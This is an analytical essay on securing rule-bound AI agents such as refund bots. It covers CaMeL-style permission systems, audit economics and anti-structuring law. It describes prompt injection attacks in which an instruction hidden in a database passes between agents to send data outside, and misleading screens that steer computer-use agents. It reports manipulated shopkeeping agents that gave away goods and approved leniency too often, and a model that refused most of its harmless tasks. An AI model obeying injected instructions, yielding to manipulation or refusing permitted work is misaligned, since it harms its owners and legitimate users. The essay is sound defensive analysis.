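A *rule-bound AI agent* is an AI system that acts on its own only within limits fixed in advance, such as permissions, budgets and thresholds. A shop might use one to pay refunds, or a company to answer email and file documents. The agent makes too many decisions for a person to approve each one, and its owner wants to check afterward that it stayed within its limits. The owner is in much the same position as the commander of an automated battery, because outsiders can profit from studying the rules.

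The pessimistic argument is that an agent held to fixed, checkable rules must lose to anyone who reads them. According to this argument, an opponent can learn any fixed rule by reading it or by trial and error, predict what the agent will do with any input, and choose an input that makes it do harm.

Opponents can learn most of an AI agent's rules, often more easily than an enemy can probe an air defense battery. Suppose a shop's agent approves refunds up to a secret limit, somewhere from $1 to $128 in whole dollars. Each claim can halve the remaining possibilities, so a fraudster needs only seven claims to find the limit, and the agent pays for every one that succeeds. The agent's actions are harder to predict if it chooses some of them at random. But even perfect prediction is useless to an opponent unless the agent will do something harmful, which depends on the kind of rule it follows.

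### Forbidding an action and rationing it

Suppose a bank announces that its AI agent will never pay an account the customer has not approved in person. A thief who reads this learns only that asking for payment is pointless. The thief cannot get around the ban by changing the amount, timing or wording of a request, because the ban does not depend on any of them. The ban must cover every way the agent could pay and rest on a fact the thief cannot fake. Something other than the agent's own judgment must also enforce it, or the thief can try to talk the agent out of it.

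Air defense batteries have bans too, but bans protect them less. If a battery may never fire into a corridor reserved for friendly aircraft, the pilots there are safe from it no matter how many people know the rule, but an enemy drone can still fly down the corridor. A ban prevents harm the system itself would do, while an air defense exists mainly to stop harm done by others. Bans are far more useful for AI agents, because much of what outsiders want from an agent is something it would have to do for them, such as sending money or revealing a file.

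Knowing the rule helps an adversary much more when the rule rations a scarce resource or acts at a threshold. Suppose the shop's agent marks 200 claims a day as doubtful, a human reviewer can check 40, and the agent pays the rest. If the reviewer takes the first 40, a fraudster can fill the queue with decoys in the morning and file the valuable claims in the afternoon. Choosing 40 at random at the end of the day gives every doubtful claim a 20 percent chance of review, regardless of when it was filed. Refusing to pay any doubtful claim without a review would remove this weakness completely, but the queue would grow by 160 claims a day.

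### Permissions outside the model

Most agents today run on large language models, which take in instructions and data as one stream of text. In a *prompt injection* attack, an attacker hides an instruction in a web page or an email, and the model may obey it as if the user had typed it. Developers can train models to resist these attacks, but *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) points out that defenses based on learned behavior generally give no hard guarantee.

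CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, enforces the limits in ordinary software around the model. Suppose a user asks an agent to find some meeting notes and send a summary to a colleague. One model receives this request but never the notes. It writes a short program that fetches the notes, has them summarized and sends the summary to the colleague. A second model summarizes the notes but cannot use tools. An interpreter runs the program and labels each piece of data with its source and the people allowed to read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies the owner's policies, which might forbid sending private data to anyone not allowed to read it.

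An instruction hidden in the notes can distort the summary, but it cannot add a second recipient, because no line of the program sends anything to one. Under this guarantee, called *control-flow integrity*, the agent takes only actions in a plan made from trusted information. Reading CaMeL's code gives an attacker no way around the guarantee. A simple sandbox offers less protection because, as *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains, a sandbox that permits email will also let an injected instruction send secrets in a plausible-looking message. CaMeL checks where the contents of each message came from.

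The guarantee can fail when agents give each other orders. In one test by Peters-Gill and colleagues, a coordinating agent got information about job applicants from a database agent and told a messaging agent to send a summary to a colleague. CaMeL protected all three agents. But the coordinator put the summary inside its order, and the summary carried an instruction hidden in the database. The messaging agent's planner treated that instruction as part of a trusted request and also emailed the data to an outside address. The repair, multi-CaMeL, sends orders and data through separate channels, and its interpreter rejects any order that contains data from a tool.

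They then ran five models through 949 attack cases in each of three configurations, with no CaMeL policies switched on.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded, no CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Every attack that got past the individual protection used the gap between agents. Multi-CaMeL's guarantee so far covers only systems where each agent takes orders from a single superior. The current interpreter can also fail to track some indirect influences on data, so the software is somewhat weaker than the design.

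### What the guarantee costs

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL as performing about as well as an unprotected agent on ordinary tasks. But in later tests on industrial maintenance tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for those two models.

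Most of the failures that Peters-Gill and colleagues saw came from fixing the plan before seeing the data. A CaMeL agent can take only the steps its planner foresaw, whereas an unprotected agent can add a step when something unexpected happens. In one kind of failure, an agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates, and the agent above it continued anyway. Missile defenders do better when they wait to decide until they can see the attack, but a language-model agent can't safely do the same, because reading the attacker's text exposes it to the attack.

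The conflict is sharper for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen, because they normally choose each click based on what they see. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write out every situation it could anticipate. Its plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with four in simpler tasks. The protected agent kept up to 57 percent of a leading model's performance when a task counted as done if any of five attempts succeeded. With a single attempt, the figure was 28 percent.

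Knowing the plan also helps someone attacking an AI agent. Even an attacker who knows the whole system cannot add new actions, but can show the agent a misleading screen that sends it down a branch of the attacker's choice. Foerster and colleagues assumed an attacker who could roughly predict the plan, and found that such attacks beat both of the cross-checks they tried. Routine steps that appear in almost every plan are the most exposed. A task that would require several coordinated deceptions, such as a transfer of funds, is harder to steer.

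A written plan does help auditors, who can inspect it before the agent acts. CaMeL checks each tool call as it comes up, so it cannot easily enforce a requirement about the whole job. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) translates the plan into a map of all the paths it could take and tests them against formal rules. If a company requires approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network, a plan that omits the approval fails immediately, and the checker returns the faulty path so the planner can fix it. The method simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe plans.

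*SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) describes another kind of protection, in which the model can only propose an action and a separate program carries it out after checking that an approval matches the exact request. Changing the recipient afterward voids the approval. The program also keeps most private data out of the model's reach. On an established set of tests, four of 629 attacks succeeded, and the agent completed 61 percent of ordinary tasks, compared with 70 percent for an unprotected agent. Ma and Schmid acknowledge that their system will still carry out a wrong action if the policy is too coarse to exclude it. For example, a refund agent could still pay a false claim for $49.

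### A refund agent that anyone can read

Suppose a shop's agent refunds any claim under $50 without review. A fraudster who wants $5,000 files a hundred claims for a few cents less than $50 each and gets almost all of it. CaMeL would not help, because the owner has authorized each payment.

A $200 limit per account caps the loss from each one, even if the fraudster knows the limit, but with 25 accounts the total is $5,000 again. The limit therefore works only as well as the shop's control over new accounts. If opening an account costs the fraudster $30 in fake documents and effort, each still yields a profit of $170, and the fraud becomes unprofitable only when an account costs more than $200. Like a Prim-Read defense, the limit forces an attacker to use more resources to do more damage, and it doesn't depend on secrecy, but the shop has to make sure that new accounts are expensive to open.

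The shop can also audit claims at random and publish the rate. Suppose a false claim brings in $50 if nobody audits it, and costs the claimant $450 if somebody does. At an audit rate of q, the average gain from a false claim is

50(1 − q) − 450q = 50 − 500q

This is zero when q is 10 percent, so a higher rate deters any claimant who cares about the average. In general, the rate has to exceed the gain divided by the gain plus the loss. Publishing the rate helps the shop, because audits deter only claimants who expect them. The shop only has to keep secret which claims it will audit until all the claims are in, and the sealed-seed method would let an outsider check that it chose them honestly.

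If an audit costs $15 and the shop audits 11 percent of claims, it spends $1.65 per claim. That is worthwhile if more than 3.3 percent of claims would be false without audits. If auditors wrongly reject one in 50 of the honest claims they check, and the customer loses the same $450, honest customers lose an average of about $1 per claim.

The calculation assumes that the shop can collect the $450. An anonymous fraudster with a disposable account simply doesn't get the refund.

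| Audit rate | Average gain per false claim, identified claimant | Average gain, anonymous claimant |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $50 | $50 |
| 5% | $25 | $47.50 |
| 10% | $0 | $45 |
| 20% | −$50 | $40 |

When claimants are anonymous, false claims stay profitable at any audit rate below 100 percent, unless filing a claim costs something. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how an AI shopkeeper at the company ran into the same difficulty. When told that people were taking goods without paying, it proposed messaging the thieves to demand the money, although nobody knew who they were.

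The shop can do better by turning part of the threshold rule into a ban. If the agent may never refund more than a customer paid, and may send refunds only to the card used for the purchase, a fraudster has to spend $5,000 to claim $5,000. Some fraudsters will still keep goods and claim they never arrived, but they can no longer get refunds for purchases they invented.

Missile defense has no counterpart to the audit. The attacker loses a missile whether it hits its target or is intercepted, so interception lowers the chance of success but adds no penalty comparable to the $450. A government may retaliate, but it will do so because of the attack, not because it chose to inspect a particular missile. The shop's audit deters dishonest people from filing, but a battery makes its decision only after the attacker has launched.

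### Making the splitting itself illegal

American banks must report cash transactions over $10,000 to the government, and the obvious way to avoid a report is to make several smaller deposits (Federal Criminal Defense Advocates' *31 U.S. Code § 5324*). In 1986 Congress made it a crime to split transactions to evade the report. It left the threshold public, though it could have kept it secret, lowered it or made it random.

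The law against splitting transactions to evade reporting also covers attempts and anyone who assists, according to govinfo's official text, *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*. The penalty is up to five years in prison, or ten if the offender is breaking another federal law at the same time or the offense is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year. The defense lawyer Combs (2026) notes in *§ 5324* that splitting is a crime even if the money is lawful. In 1994 the Supreme Court ruled in Ratzlaf that prosecutors also had to prove defendants knew splitting was illegal. Congress removed that requirement the same year, and the Department of Justice explains that prosecutors now have to prove only that the defendant meant to evade the report.

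A bank clerk applies a simple rule that anyone can check, and a court later decides whether someone was gaming it. The clerk would find purpose hard to judge, since a shopkeeper who deposits $9,000 every Friday may be hiding something or may just take in that much each week. A refund agent could divide the work similarly by paying small claims automatically, adding up those that seem to come from the same person, and passing suspicious groups to a human investigator.

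A public threshold can help investigators, because people who game it tend to claim amounts just below it. If honest claims under $50 are spread evenly, about one in 50 will fall between $49 and $50. If one in five does, some people are probably gaming the threshold. A fraudster can avoid this pattern by varying the amounts, but then needs more claims to steal the same sum. The threat of prison, like the audit, works only on people the authorities can identify, so neither is much use against a foreign gang with stolen identities.

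### Would a looser agent do better?

A sensible human clerk who received a hundred claims for $49.99 from one customer would stop paying long before the last one, even if the rules allowed them all. An agent that uses judgment is attractive because it might likewise detect that someone is following a rule's wording to defeat its purpose, and because an opponent can't look up its decisions in advance.

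Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, a 2026 document on how the company wants its Claude models to behave, generally favors judgment over rules, with a few absolute prohibitions. Anthropic argues that rules often fail to cover situations that arise and do harm when a model follows them rigidly. It also thinks training a model on a narrow rule can worsen its wider behavior. For example, a model taught to always recommend professional help, even when this is not in the person's interest, might learn to put protecting itself ahead of that person. Anthropic presents this as its current understanding and gives no measurements for it in the document.

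In the same document, Anthropic grants that rules are more predictable, make violations easier to spot and are harder for a manipulator to get around. It considers them most appropriate when errors are severe, when judgment may not be robust enough, or when a lack of firm commitments would "create exploitable incentives for manipulation". An agent that hands out money to strangers is a good example of the last case.

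Anthropic's shopkeeping experiment is vivid evidence against relying on an agent's judgment. A Claude model called Claudius ran a small shop in the company's office, and employees tried to outwit it. In the first phase, they talked it into handing out discount codes and giving away goods, including a tungsten cube. For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models, gave Claudius better tools and made another AI agent its chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The chief executive approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic notes that the two agents shared many blind spots because they ran on the same underlying model. An argument that persuades one copy of a model may well persuade another, so having a second copy review decisions is a weak safeguard.

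Forcing Claudius to follow procedures, such as checking prices and delivery times before making an offer, was among the changes that helped most. This is only moderate evidence for rules. Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions during the same period, so the results do not isolate the effect of the procedures. It also had not trained Claudius for the job or added new defenses against manipulation, and its employees had months to practice.

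Newer models provide better evidence for relying on a model's judgment. In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, 36.1 percent of attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1 without CaMeL and none against GPT-5.5. They warn that this does not make GPT-5.5 immune, because they used a fixed set of attacks, and adaptive attacks in a large public competition had succeeded against every leading model tested. Only 1.5 percent of attacks succeeded against Fable 5, but it also refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks, possibly because it detected that the environment was designed for testing attacks. A low attack success rate can also mean that a model is too weak to carry out the attacker's instructions. Only 2.1 percent of attacks succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, but it could complete only 28 percent of ordinary tasks.

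Being hard to predict from the outside also gives an agent little protection. KataGo followed no written rules, but an attacker that could practice against it still found a way to win. Anyone can practice on a refund agent by talking to it, and a fraudster loses little when an attempt fails.

A shop can combine the two approaches by letting the agent use judgment only to be stricter than the rules. Suppose a fraudster with one account would take $200 under the rules alone. An agent with complete freedom might refuse half of the false claims, reducing the average loss to $100, but the fraudster might occasionally talk it into paying $5,000. If this works in more than about 2 percent of cases, the shop loses more than it would under the rules alone. Even at 1 percent per attempt, someone who tries a hundred times has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. With an agent that can refuse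 a claim or call a person but can't exceed the limits, the shop also loses $100 on average, and never more than $200 per account.

Enforcing those limits outside the model, as CaMeL and the system by Ma and Schmid do with permissions, would stop a persuasive fraudster from removing them. The agent would still turn away some honest customers, as Fable 5 did with harmless tasks. Its refusals would also be harder to audit than its payments, because auditors could check a payment against a number but would have to judge whether a refusal was reasonable.
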